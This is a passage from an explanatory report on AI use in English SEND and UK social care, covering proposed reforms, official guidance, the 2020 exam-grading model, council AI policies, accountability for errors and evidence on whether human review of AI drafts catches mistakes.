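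An area plan can affect decisions about individual support plans if it contains a target. Booth and Lucas (2026), in *Expert staff shortages are key threat to £1.8bn SEND reform plans*, found draft plans that proposed targets or "success measures" for reducing the number of statutory support plans. By law, the decision to assess Amina depends on her needs, so an officer couldn't refuse because the council had reached its number for the year. The officer might still feel pressure to meet the target, and the refusal letter would be unlikely to mention it. That danger exists whoever wrote the target, but AI makes it worse if the number comes from a template and nobody in the council has worked out whether it suits local children.

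### How the SEND Bill could move decisions

The government set out its reforms in a white paper on 23 February 2026. Blake Morgan's *England's SEND reform white paper* explains that ministers want EHC plans to be reserved by 2035 for children with the most complex needs. Children with special needs would have a more flexible individual support plan, whether or not they also had an EHC plan. Tirraoro (2026), in *Early 2027 for Education and SEND Bill*, says the legislation is due in early 2027, so the current law still governs every request.

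If Parliament agrees, schools will take over more of the important decisions from councils. The Local Government Association's *SEND Reform* welcomes this and expects more children to get help in their local school without an assessment or a statutory plan. These children would depend on what their school wrote and did.

The Tribunal would also lose power. At present it can order a council to change the needs and provision in a plan and to name a different school. Under the proposals, the Law Gazette reports, the Tribunal could no longer decide which school or other setting a child should attend, though it could quash the council's decision. The council would presumably decide again, perhaps with the same software. The solicitor Polly Sweeney, quoted in the Law Gazette's *Predetermined ‘packages’ of support will displace current provision*, finds it hard to reconcile ministers' talk of children's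 rights with proposals that appear to weaken enforceable provision.

Appeals are the strongest outside check on a badly drafted plan, and councils lose more than 99 per cent of cases, according to the same Law Gazette article. But few families appeal. Parents brought about 3,700 appeals over the content of plans in 2025, when councils issued more than 110,000 new plans. Some parents never notice a weak sentence or lack the energy to fight it, so the small number of appeals does not prove that a council's drafts are sound.

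### What the Department for Education tells teachers

Schools already have official advice about AI and support plans. The Department for Education sets out its formal position in *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) in education* (2023), a policy paper it has since updated. Its training material, *The safe and effective use of AI in education* (2026), is more practical. The Chiltern Learning Trust and the Chartered College of Teaching developed this material with the department and updated it in May 2026.

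Department for Education guidance allows teachers to use AI to draft a school's own special needs support plan, according to Kenney in *DfE guidance suggests schools use AI to draft SEND support plans*. They shouldn't let AI decide whether a pupil has a special educational need, or write contributions to an EHC plan "without a significant professional review". So the guidance permits an AI draft of a statutory contribution if a professional reviews it properly. It addresses schools, not the council officers who write EHC plans.

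A school might use AI to write its advice about Amina, and the council's tool might then summarise that advice. Neither the teacher nor the case officer would then have written the sentence in her plan, and each might assume that the other had checked it. If the reforms move children from EHC plans to school support plans, those children will have plans for which the guidance more readily accepts AI drafting.

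On marking, the June 2025 version limited AI to "low-stakes" work and told teachers to check the results (BBC News' *Teachers can use AI to save time on marking, new guidance says*). The 2026 material allows teachers to use AI to draft comments on common misconceptions or suggest next steps. It warns that a language model can give different answers to the same question and so may mark inconsistently. It also notes that teachers learn about their pupils by marking, much as practitioners may think through a case by writing it up. AI should not make "summative judgements or predictions" about attainment, which rules out using it to decide a final grade. Teachers should not enter pupils' personal data without explicit approval and safeguards.

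The department has better evidence on lesson planning than councils have on EHC plans. An Education Endowment Foundation study found that teachers who used AI spent 31 per cent less time on planning, with no significant difference in the quality of the materials. Councils' published pilots have not measured both time and quality.

### The exam grades of 2020

The best-known case of software grading pupils involved exam regulators rather than councils, and a statistical model much simpler than today's AI. When governments cancelled the summer 2020 exams because of the pandemic, England's regulator, Ofqual, asked schools to submit, for each subject, the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest.

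The model then predicted a set of grades for the class. It started from the school's results in that subject in recent years and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. Pupils received the predicted grades in rank order. Suppose a school had 20 history pupils and the model predicted two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The pupil her teachers ranked third would get a B, even if they had given her an A and her work deserved it. In large classes the teachers' grades had no effect on the result. Pupils in classes of about five or fewer received their teachers' grades, and for classes in between the model combined the teachers' grades with its own predictions. The use of teachers' grades in small classes helped private schools, which have more such classes.

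Ofqual had reason to adjust teachers' grades, which would have raised the share of A-levels at A or A* from about 25 per cent in 2019 to about 38 per cent. Some schools had also been more generous than others. The model kept national results close to those of earlier years by basing each pupil's grade partly on the school's past results. An outstanding student at a school with weak results could therefore lose a grade because of how earlier pupils had performed.

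On 13 August, 39.1 per cent of A-level grades in England were lower than the teachers' grades, nearly all by one grade, and 2.2 per cent were higher. Scotland had abandoned a similar system two days earlier. Some universities had withdrawn places, students protested, and lawyers prepared challenges; de Coverley worked on the litigation. On 17 August Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, and Ofqual dropped the model. Williamson said it had produced more significant inconsistencies than an appeals process could resolve. Pupils received the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's. Wales and Northern Ireland also switched to teachers' grades that day, and GCSE results followed the same approach.

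Ofqual maintained that the model did not make automated decisions, because teachers and exam board staff took part. The ICO repeated that position without ruling on it, and the withdrawal came before any court ruled on it. The claim looks weak against the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, under which entering data does not count as involvement in the decision. Teachers supplied their grades and rankings before the model ran. Exam board staff could approve the results as a whole, but nobody checked whether each student's grade was right.

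The 2025 reform would make such a model easier to justify today, because it used no health data and so would fall outside the strictest rules. The exam boards would instead owe every pupil the four safeguards, including human review on request. But the model lowered about 280,000 A-level grades, and no exam board could have reviewed even a tenth of them in the few days before universities filled their places.

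## The rules councils set for staff, and who answers for mistakes

A right to human review would have helped few pupils in 2020, because the exam boards had no time to carry out the reviews. A council can avoid that problem by deciding, before it starts using a tool, what staff may use it for, who checks the output and what happens if a check fails. Staff should find the answers in national guidance, council manuals and professional standards, but many of these documents contain little more than advice to be careful.

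### National guidance in the four nations

England's November 2026 guidance, *AI in social care*, comes with a quick guide for practitioners. The Department for Education and the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) aimed it mainly at councils, describe it as "foundational" and expect to add further resources. DHSC says it sets out principles on governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight, and should reduce variation between organisations. Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias* reports that such variation was a concern when the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) issued its own practice guidance on AI. Luke Geoghegan, BASW's head of policy, said there was "no uniform or standard approach".

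Councils must follow the statutory guidance that ministers issue under the Care Act unless they have good reason to depart from it. *AI in social care* is non-statutory, so councils have no such duty to follow it, although a court might still consider it when deciding whether a council behaved reasonably.

The departments consulted people who use the tools. The Department for Education ran a call for evidence on children's services until 1 May, and the health department funded the discussions with suppliers and councils that Lacey summarised. Social Finance's *Facilitating the national conversation on AI in children's social care* (2026) describes practitioner groups that ran from June to October. The last group met only weeks before publication, which may be one reason the departments promise more.

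The guidance covers social care, so it leaves out the council officer who drafts Amina's EHC plan, as the department's advice to schools does.

Scotland's interim guidance has more on how an organisation should run its AI. McLaughlin, Dickie and Wallace (2026) sent *Interim Guidance on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* to the chief executives of councils and health boards on 17 August, on behalf of the Scottish Government, the councils' association COSLA and the Digital Office for Scottish Local Government. They encourage every organisation to have an oversight group with a mix of expertise, which can be an existing group as long as everyone knows it has the job. Organisations should document risks and controls, involve trade unions early and consider who is liable under their supplier contracts. They also refer to a draft policy under which councils would have data ethics boards,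 with members of the public where possible, to approve and monitor AI projects.

The three officials repeat that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. They add that they do not see AI "on its own" as a way to reduce headcount. This advice does not apply in England, where Worcestershire is consulting on removing 22 posts.

The main document in Wales, Social Care Wales' *AI Guide for the social care sector in Wales* (July 2025), is for workers. It says that human connection, experience and judgement should "always take precedence and make the final decisions". A Social Care Wales training video script presents a worker who is open about using AI and knows that she "owns the final result".

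Scotland's social care regulator, the SSSC, adapted the Welsh text for its own workforce. *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells workers to get consent, check AI recommendations before acting on them and never rely on AI as their only source. It also tells them, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." NISCC, the social care regulator in Northern Ireland, takes a gentler approach in a learning resource that presents the argument that writing notes prompts reflection, and asks workers what they think about using Copilot or Magic Notes to write them.

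### The same chapter in several manuals

Council manuals should turn these principles into instructions. In spring 2026, several English councils added largely the same chapter on AI to their adult social care manuals. Bromley Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) and Islington Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) match almost word for word. Wokingham Borough Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) and Sutton Council's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026) open with the same text.

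The wording comes from tri.x, which supplies procedure manuals to councils. Its template, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care*, ends with a note for the customer to add information about the AI tools used locally, or a link to local guidance. Islington and Bromley removed the note and put nothing in its place. Both councils tell staff to know "any local policy" and to ask their line manager if in doubt, so fuller rules may exist, but they are not in the manual.

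Other organisations have been more specific on the same points:

| Point | Islington's and Bromley's chapter | A more specific example |
|---|---|---|
| Approved tools | None named | Newcastle names its transcription tool and the models behind it |
| Banned uses | None, beyond replacing professional judgement | Schools should not let AI decide whether a pupil has a special educational need |
| Who checks | "Human oversight", with no job title | In Newcastle, the practitioner must review a draft before it counts as finished |
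| What staff record | How they made decisions, with no mention of AI's part | The ICO's draft guidance asks for a record of how a person was involved |
| What people are told | A general reference to informed consent | Newcastle's staff ask first, and use pen and paper if anyone objects |
| After an error | No procedure | SSSC tells workers to report it to their manager straight away |

The shared chapter covers transcription, fall sensors, voice assistants, risk analysis and chatbots with a single instruction to use them carefully, but a social worker needs more than care to tell whether a risk score is right. Short, general rules do have a good argument in their favour. Social Work England reports that some participants at the Birmingham roundtable in May preferred broad principles because detailed guidance would soon be out of date. A council could keep the principles in the manual and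 list the approved tools and their permitted uses on a separate page that is easy to update.

A list would also protect staff. Geoghegan pointed out that social workers will come across AI when they search the web, even if their employer has not introduced it. A worker who pastes Margaret's history into a free chatbot is probably breaking data protection law, whatever the council's rules are. One who reads an AI summary at the top of her search results may not realise that she is using AI. If she uses an approved tool for an approved task and something goes wrong, she can show that the council chose the tool.

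The privacy notice Islington gives families about EHCP Plus is more precise than anything in its adult care chapter for staff, although adult social care records are just as sensitive.

### Setting limits before a tool goes live

A data protection impact assessment is a written assessment that the UK GDPR requires before an organisation uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. A tool that records vulnerable adults at home and sends details of their health to a supplier almost certainly needs one. The council must:

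1. describe what it will do with the data, and why
2. assess whether this is necessary and proportionate
3. assess the risks to the people concerned
4. set out how it will deal with those risks

The council must also take advice from its data protection officer and, where appropriate, ask for the views of the people affected. If a high risk remains, the council must consult the Information Commission before it starts.

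In the fourth task, the council can turn a general promise into a limit. Transcription might turn Margaret's "I can't get in the bath" into "I can", so the council could set a minimum time for keeping recordings. The tool might also make more errors with people who have had a stroke, so the council could ban its use with stroke survivors until it has tested the tool on similar speech. If the supplier later adds a feature that identifies gaps in support, the council should reassess the risks, because they have changed. McLaughlin and colleagues also warn that risks can shift once a system is in use, and say that organisations should understand how suppliers manage updates.

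A completed impact assessment can still be inadequate. In *Bridges*, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had not properly assessed the risks to people's rights, because their assessment failed to deal with how much freedom officers had to choose whom to look for and where. A council would make a similar mistake if it wrote "a social worker will check every draft" without asking whether she had time. If she produces 20 drafts a week and a proper check takes 15 minutes, she needs five hours a week for checking. Unless the council allows for those hours, it cannot rely on her checks as its main safeguard.

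The council also depends on the supplier for much of the evidence about a tool. Blackmore (2026), in *Innovation, AI and social work practice*, says her inbox at Social Work England is full of emails from companies that want her to endorse their products. Research in Practice's *Developing ethical AI for social work* advises buyers to look beyond the sales pitch and require evidence of reliability and error rates before they buy. The best time for a council to ask is before it signs the contract and trains its staff, because a disappointing answer is much harder to act on afterwards.

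Councils write and approve their own impact assessments and do not have to publish them. The government's public register of algorithmic tools partly fills that gap. Public bodies use a standard form, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, to describe what a tool does, who supplies it, what data it uses, how people review its output and what risks it carries. Central government departments must complete the form for many of their tools, but councils can choose whether to. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants the government to require this kind of reporting (Eichler, 2026).

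Nobody has to judge whether a tool is good enough before a council registers it, and the council can publish the entry after staff have started using the tool. But an entry lets outsiders hold the council to what it wrote. Newcastle has stated publicly that none of the models in its transcription tool makes decisions. If a resident there received a draft assessment with "not eligible" already filled in, she could quote that statement back to the council. Without an entry, she might never learn that software was involved. Publishing the impact assessment alongside the entry would help her more, because it should show which risks the council knew about and what it promised to do about them.

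### Accountability, blame and legal liability

Suppose nobody catches the error about the bath, so the council refuses Margaret help with washing and she falls while trying to bathe alone. Her daughter wants to know who is responsible, but "responsible" could mean several things.

Accountability is the obligation to give anyone entitled to it an explanation of what happened, and to put right what can be put right. Blame is a judgement that someone behaved worse than they should have, given what they knew and could do. Legal liability means the law can impose a consequence, such as compensation. The council is accountable to Margaret even if nobody is to blame, and a manager could deserve blame without being personally liable.

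| | What they should answer for | When blame would be fair | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social worker | The record she approved | She had time to check it and didn't | Action by her employer or Social Work England |
| Team manager | Approving the assessment and setting the workload | The manager knew that staff had no time to check | Action by the employer, and by a regulator if registered |
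| Council | The refusal, the choice of tool and the rules for using it | It skipped testing or ignored known errors | A fresh decision, an ombudsman's finding, possibly compensation |
| Supplier | How the tool performs | It hid a fault it knew about | A contract claim by the council, or regulatory action |

The social worker is unlikely to have to pay Margaret anything. Courts usually hold an employer liable for its employees' negligence at work, although negligence claims over councils' care functions are hard to win. The council also controls the data, so a claim under data protection law would naturally be made against it.

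Professional sanctions are different because an employer can't accept them on behalf of its staff. Social Work England can warn a social worker, restrict or suspend her practice, or remove her from the register. It considers whether she is fit to practise now, so one honest mistake she has learned from is unlikely to end her career, though a habit of approving drafts without reading them might.

The social work regulator can act without a special rule about AI. According to the tri.x chapter's summary, its professional standards already require social workers to be accountable for their practice, keep clear and accurate records that show how they made decisions, and avoid unlawful or unethical uses of technology. The Health and Care Professions Council has no guidance specific to AI either, but its standards on confidentiality, consent and records apply to occupational therapists who use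 it.

These standards bind only people on a professional register. The case officer who drafts Amina's plan and the lead practitioner for a child in need may not be registered. If either approves a bad AI draft, there may be no professional regulator to hold them to account, so the council's own rules matter more.

### Who should answer for a tool the council bought

Social Work England expects its registrants to answer for what they sign. In a March presentation, Blackmore (2026) made individual social workers responsible for the accuracy of their records and for how they use AI. This makes sense because the social worker was in Margaret's kitchen, so she is better placed than anyone else at the council to notice errors in the draft. If she could blame the software, she would have less reason to read the draft carefully. She would also be responsible for a report that a student drafted for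 her, and it is hard to see why she should owe Margaret less care when a machine drafts it.

Critics reply that the social worker controls very little of what goes wrong. The council chose the tool, the template and how long to keep the audio, and the supplier can change the model without her knowing. Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports the Ada Lovelace Institute's warning that employers and policymakers are not fully mitigating the risks, so frontline workers have to "navigate these challenges on their own". One manager in the institute's study wanted to test whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. Social workers would then have twice as many drafts to check and sign because of a target their manager set.

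The comparison with a student also has a weakness. A supervisor knows her student, can ask how he reached a conclusion and can stop giving him work if he keeps making things up. A social worker usually can't do any of this with a tool her council has told her to use.

The lack of training strengthens the critics' case. According to Blackmore, 86 per cent of social workers who graduated in the past five years had no specific training in using AI as part of their education. Some graduated before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so their universities could hardly have prepared them for it. They still have to meet the same standard of accuracy, and employers are the obvious ones to train them.

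Social Work England does not say that the individual is solely responsible. The same presentation describes governance by employers and at national level as "important", and Blackmore calls regulation, governance and oversight "key" in her blog. However, Social Work England can hold a social worker to account for failing to check her records, but it does not regulate councils and can't sanction one for buying a poor tool.

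Participants at the Birmingham roundtable discussed whether guidance could prevent problems before they became fitness to practise cases. Social Work England records that they also debated whether prescriptive guidance might contradict the principle that social workers are accountable for their own use of AI. The two seem mostly compatible. Drivers are no less accountable for their speed because a sign tells them the limit, and a social worker can defend herself more easily if she knows what counts as an adequate check. Munro's old concern that people who follow a procedure may stop thinking is still relevant, however. A rule could require social workers to compare a statement with the recording wherever it affects eligibility, and leave them to decide what else needs attention.

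The other professional bodies have answered only parts of the question. BASW's practice guidance is for social workers who know little about AI, and warns them about hallucinations, bias and missing context. This makes them better at checking AI output but gives them no more say over what their employers buy. The warning about legal action appeared as news in BASW's magazine and isn't a formal BASW position. Of the two chief social workers for England, Isabelle Trowler comes closer to the critics. The Department of Health and Social Care reports that she welcomed the November guidance and said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". Sarah McClinton said that the guidance would help the sector use AI safely and with confidence, which leaves open who answers when something goes wrong.

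In the Professional Standards Authority's *Joint Statement of Intent on Supporting the safe, effective and ethical use* (2026), the authority, ten regulators and 28 accredited registers committed to shared principles for health and care professionals who use AI. The authority oversees the regulators, including Social Work England. ICT&health's *UK health regulators unite on professional use of AI* reports that the statement, published on 17 September, lists overreliance and the erosion of professional judgement among the risks, but that the principles were still to come.

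The regulators had already discussed the problem at a workshop in February. The report, the Professional Standards Authority's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), asks whether responsibility lies with the professional, the employer, the developer or the regulator. Service users and members of the public took part, but professionals who use AI were not represented because, according to the Authority, they had separate events. That explanation is reasonable, but the people most likely to face a complaint were still missing from a discussion about who should answer it. The ten regulators cover social workers only in England, so the other three nations would have to adopt the principles separately.

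The fairest approach is to hold each party responsible for what it controlled. If the software linked each sentence to the audio and the social worker had 20 minutes to check but spent two, the missed "can't" is largely her fault. If the council had already deleted the recording, or had booked her next visit for ten minutes later, the council should carry most of the blame. If the supplier had changed the speech recognition model without telling anyone, the council should take that up with the supplier. In every case the council remains accountable to Margaret, who should not have to work out who was at fault.

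### What to do after an error

A council that accepts this division can write it into its error procedure. The council should first correct Margaret's record, keep a copy of the original draft and decide again about help with washing. It should tell her what happened, including the software's role. The social worker should also report the error to whoever manages the tool, so that they can check other people's files for the same fault.

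The council should consider whether she did anything wrong only after that. If the first response to a report is a disciplinary meeting, the next social worker will probably correct the sentence without reporting it. None of the social workers in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study reported that they had missed an AI error in their own records, perhaps partly because they were reluctant to admit it.

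Correcting an error in one file does not normally fix the tool. Social Care Wales tells workers that AI "gets better because it's continually learning", which could suggest that the software learns from every edit. A language model in a transcription tool usually changes only when a company retrains, replaces or reconfigures it, so somebody has to tell the supplier about the fault.

The contract should require the supplier to pass such reports on to its other customers. Many councils use the same product, so a fault that one social worker notices in Margaret's assessment could be undetected in other councils' files.

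## How to test whether human review works

A supplier can fix a fault only after somebody notices it, and councils mostly rely on the person who reviews the draft to do that. When a council says that a professional reviews every AI draft, it could be making any of three claims:

- **A reviewer exists.** A named person signed Margaret's assessment.
- **The reviewer looks.** That person read the draft and compared it with something.
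- **The reviewer catches errors.** If the draft said that Margaret can get in the bath when she had said she can't, the reviewer would probably have corrected it.

Margaret is protected only if her reviewer catches errors, and councils' published pilots have hardly measured this.

### What sign-offs, timings and edits can show

| Evidence | Does a reviewer exist? | Does the reviewer look? | Does the reviewer catch errors? |
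|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off log | Yes | No evidence | No evidence |
| Time spent on review | Yes | Can show that nobody read it | No evidence |
| Edits and overrides | Yes | Some evidence | Only if the council knows which outputs were wrong |
| Audit against the recording | No evidence | Some evidence | Shows the errors left on file |
| Errors planted in training copies | No evidence | Some evidence | Yes, for the kinds of error planted |

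A sign-off log tells the council whom to ask about a mistake, but not whether that person read the draft.

Short review times are more informative than long ones. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs six minutes to read a 1,500-word assessment, so a review time of 40 seconds is good evidence that nobody read it. A review time of 20 minutes could mean a careful comparison or a phone call with the draft open. If the tool links sentences to the audio, a record that the social worker played a relevant passage, such as one about bathing, would be better evidence of checking than the review time.

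Edit rates vary so much between individuals that they are hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports edits to 960 notes that AI drafted for doctors. The doctors left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched and changed a median of 9 per cent of the words. One doctor changed 1.9 per cent of the words on average and another 69.3 per cent. The second may have been more careful, or fussier about style. It therefore helps to record what kinds of changes people make. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, researchers sorted the edits to notes from 200 appointments by type. Changes to facts such as orders for tests (40 per cent) and symptoms (30 per cent) were much more common than changes of style (7 per cent).

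Councils are most likely to be asked for their override rate, which is how often staff reject or correct what the software produced. A low rate is weak evidence of whether review works. If 2 per cent of drafts contain a serious error, a perfect reviewer corrects 2 per cent of drafts and someone who approves everything corrects none, so their rates are almost the same. A reviewer who rewrote 2 per cent of drafts at random would match the perfect reviewer's rate but miss nearly every error. The rate is more useful for spotting changes that need investigation. For example, if it halves in the month that caseloads go up, a manager should find out why.

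### Auditing 2,000 drafts a month

An audit checks signed records against the original recordings. In an invented example, a council's transcription tool produces 2,000 drafts a month, of which 40 (2 per cent) contain a serious error. Reviewers catch 30 of these (75 per cent) and sign the other ten uncorrected, so one signed record in 200 is seriously wrong.

The council picks 100 signed records at random from the past year, and an auditor listens to each recording. Since 0.5 per cent of records contain a serious error, there is about a 61 per cent chance (0.995^100) that the sample contains none. In that case the council concludes that review is working, even though 120 seriously wrong records went on file that year.

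An audit that finds no errors would not prove that reviewers catch any. If reviewers missed all 40 errors every month, 2 per cent of signed records would be wrong, and an audit of 100 records would still have about a 13 per cent chance of finding none.

The auditor needs about 600 records for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Conversations in Swindon's pilot averaged 35 minutes, so listening to 600 recordings of that length would take 350 hours, or more than nine weeks of full-time work. The council could reduce the hours by concentrating on records where an error would matter most, such as refusals, or where errors are more likely, such as visits to people who have had a stroke. It would find more errors, but it could not use the results to estimate the error rate across all records.

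The council also needs to know how good its records are without AI. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one invention. Six doctors had also written up the same cases by hand, and in the six cases with omissions, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft. An auditor who looked only at the AI drafts would have blamed the software for omissions that doctors also make. The invention was a record of treatment that nobody had given, including a splint. Five of the six doctors deleted it, and the least experienced left it in.

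### Planting errors where they can't hurt anyone

An auditor measuring how many errors reviewers catch would have to compare about 2,000 drafts with their recordings to find 40 real errors. The council can instead put 40 known errors into training copies, which never enter anyone's file, and count how many its staff catch.

If staff find 30 of the 40 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 75 per cent. Chance affects this result, because a different 40 errors might have been easier or harder to find. By a standard statistical method, the true rate is likely to be between roughly 60 and 86 per cent. At those rates, between about six and 16 of the 40 serious errors in a month's drafts would stay on file. Planting 160 errors would roughly halve the width of the range. The results apply to the team rather than to individuals, because a social worker who misses two of four planted errors may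 just have been unlucky.

The test should include every kind of error that matters, including reversed meanings ("can" for "can't"), inventions (a fall that never happened), misattributions (the daughter's words attributed to Margaret) and omissions (a hot lunch left out). *For the record*, a review of clinical transcription tools, reports that omissions may be especially hard to spot. The test also needs plenty of drafts with no errors, since a reviewer who changed everything would otherwise get full marks.

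Tests that use training copies can make staff look better or worse at catching errors than they are in real work. People read more carefully when they know they are being tested, and they stay more suspicious when one draft in three contains an error than when one in 50 does. But a social worker who was not at the visit can't check the draft against her memory of it. A council could get closer to real conditions by having staff interview an actor and review the draft a few days later.

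Risk scores need a different test. The council can ask a social worker for her own assessment first, then show her a score that is known to be wrong and see whether she changes a correct answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, uses this measure because it separates the software's influence from mistakes people would have made anyway. The test works only where somebody knows the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) notes that it is hard to prove a machine swayed a reviewer when the unbiased outcome is unknown. It is therefore far easier for a council to test whether staff notice a wrong date of birth than whether a score has changed their view of what counts as a "significant" effect on Margaret's wellbeing.

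### What experiments on automation bias have found

Most of the recent experiments involve doctors. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, the doctors sent between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that they missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. These figures imply that in about a fifth or more of the faulty drafts, a doctor edited the text but left the error in. Staff surveys and edit rates would therefore both have overstated how well this review worked.

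Experienced reviewers are less likely to be misled by wrong AI suggestions, but it still happens often. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Radiologists might stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30 per cent of the time, so the size of the fall may not carry over to ordinary work.

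How the software presents its output also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a labelling task. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and those with a more favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A social worker who must write a justification before changing an indicative budget faces the same kind of obstacle.

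A warning can help reviewers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT available. The researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and a traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, though the true difference could be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. A council could ask its supplier for a similar warning beside any sentence that the transcript does not support.

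The largest study of people who make decisions about other people is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done a task, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done it well. One group had no AI, a second had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

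The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the discriminatory model they discriminated against women. Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. A council with an override rate that high might think its oversight was excellent, but in this study the discriminatory model still changed who got the job.

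In follow-up interviews, participants wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions were right. They also put their employer's interests above their own view of fairness. A social worker whose manager wants the backlog cleared may well do the same. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions and giving reviewers data about their performance.

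Other results are more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on the kind of work they actually do, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the answer. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Reviewers can catch errors, but the results vary too much for a council to assume a catch rate without testing its own staff on its own tool.

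### The screeners who overrode a faulty score

The best evidence from children's services comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses official records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

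The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the model wrong data, often zeros, so that some scores were too high or too low. The fault created an experiment that nobody could ethically have set up. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners had seen for 11,802 reports with those the model should have produced.

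The screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Their decisions moved closer to its scores after it arrived, yet they sent for investigation only 66 per cent of the cases it marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those where that label was wrong. They were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases shown with a score between 11 and 15, they sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest. More than half of the underscored cases that were investigated led to the family receiving services, compared with 15 per cent of the others, which suggests that the screeners had spotted real problems.

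De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that screeners could still hear the call and look at the underlying records, which held the correct facts. They think it also helped that screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Nobody knows whether staff who start after a tool is introduced would do as well. The council staff and suppliers who spoke to Lacey worried about students and newly qualified social workers who use AI before they have learned to record and analyse a case themselves.

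The study is limited because most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and the "right" score was still only a prediction. Screeners also followed more than half of the wrong mandatory labels, though they may sometimes have had other reasons to investigate. Even so, it shows that experienced staff caught a fault in a live system without being warned about it. Social workers who see a score without the facts behind it would lack one of the advantages that made this possible.

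### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2021) makes the broadest criticism of promises of human review in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies from around the world, including UK data protection law. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human input. All of them assumed that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that most of the evidence shows they can't. People defer to wrong advice, reject good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more.

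His second step is about politics. If everyone wrongly believes that human oversight works, promising it makes a flawed tool look safe enough to buy. It also shifts blame for the tool's errors to staff, whom managers can discipline while still praising the tool for its successes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

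Green also objects to judging oversight by how often people override the software. Some official guidance, including an earlier version of the ICO's, warned that a decision may count as solely automated if the human reviewer agrees with the software too often. Green replies that an agency should improve or stop using software that needs frequent correction.

He would make an agency justify each tool in writing before using it, with evidence that the tool suits the decision and that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only with democratic approval. A council could do this through a committee that meets in public. Walter (2023) similarly argues, in a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, that human monitors should be used only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand.

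The evidence may be less one-sided than Green suggests. He cites the Allegheny study himself as an exception, and studies of experts doing their own kind of work have found weaker evidence of automation bias than studies of paid online workers. Much of his evidence also concerns forecasts. He rightly points out that agencies buy forecasting systems because they predict better than people do, then ask people to check them. That objection does not apply when a transcription tool drafts a record of a home visit, because the social worker can check the draft against her own memory.

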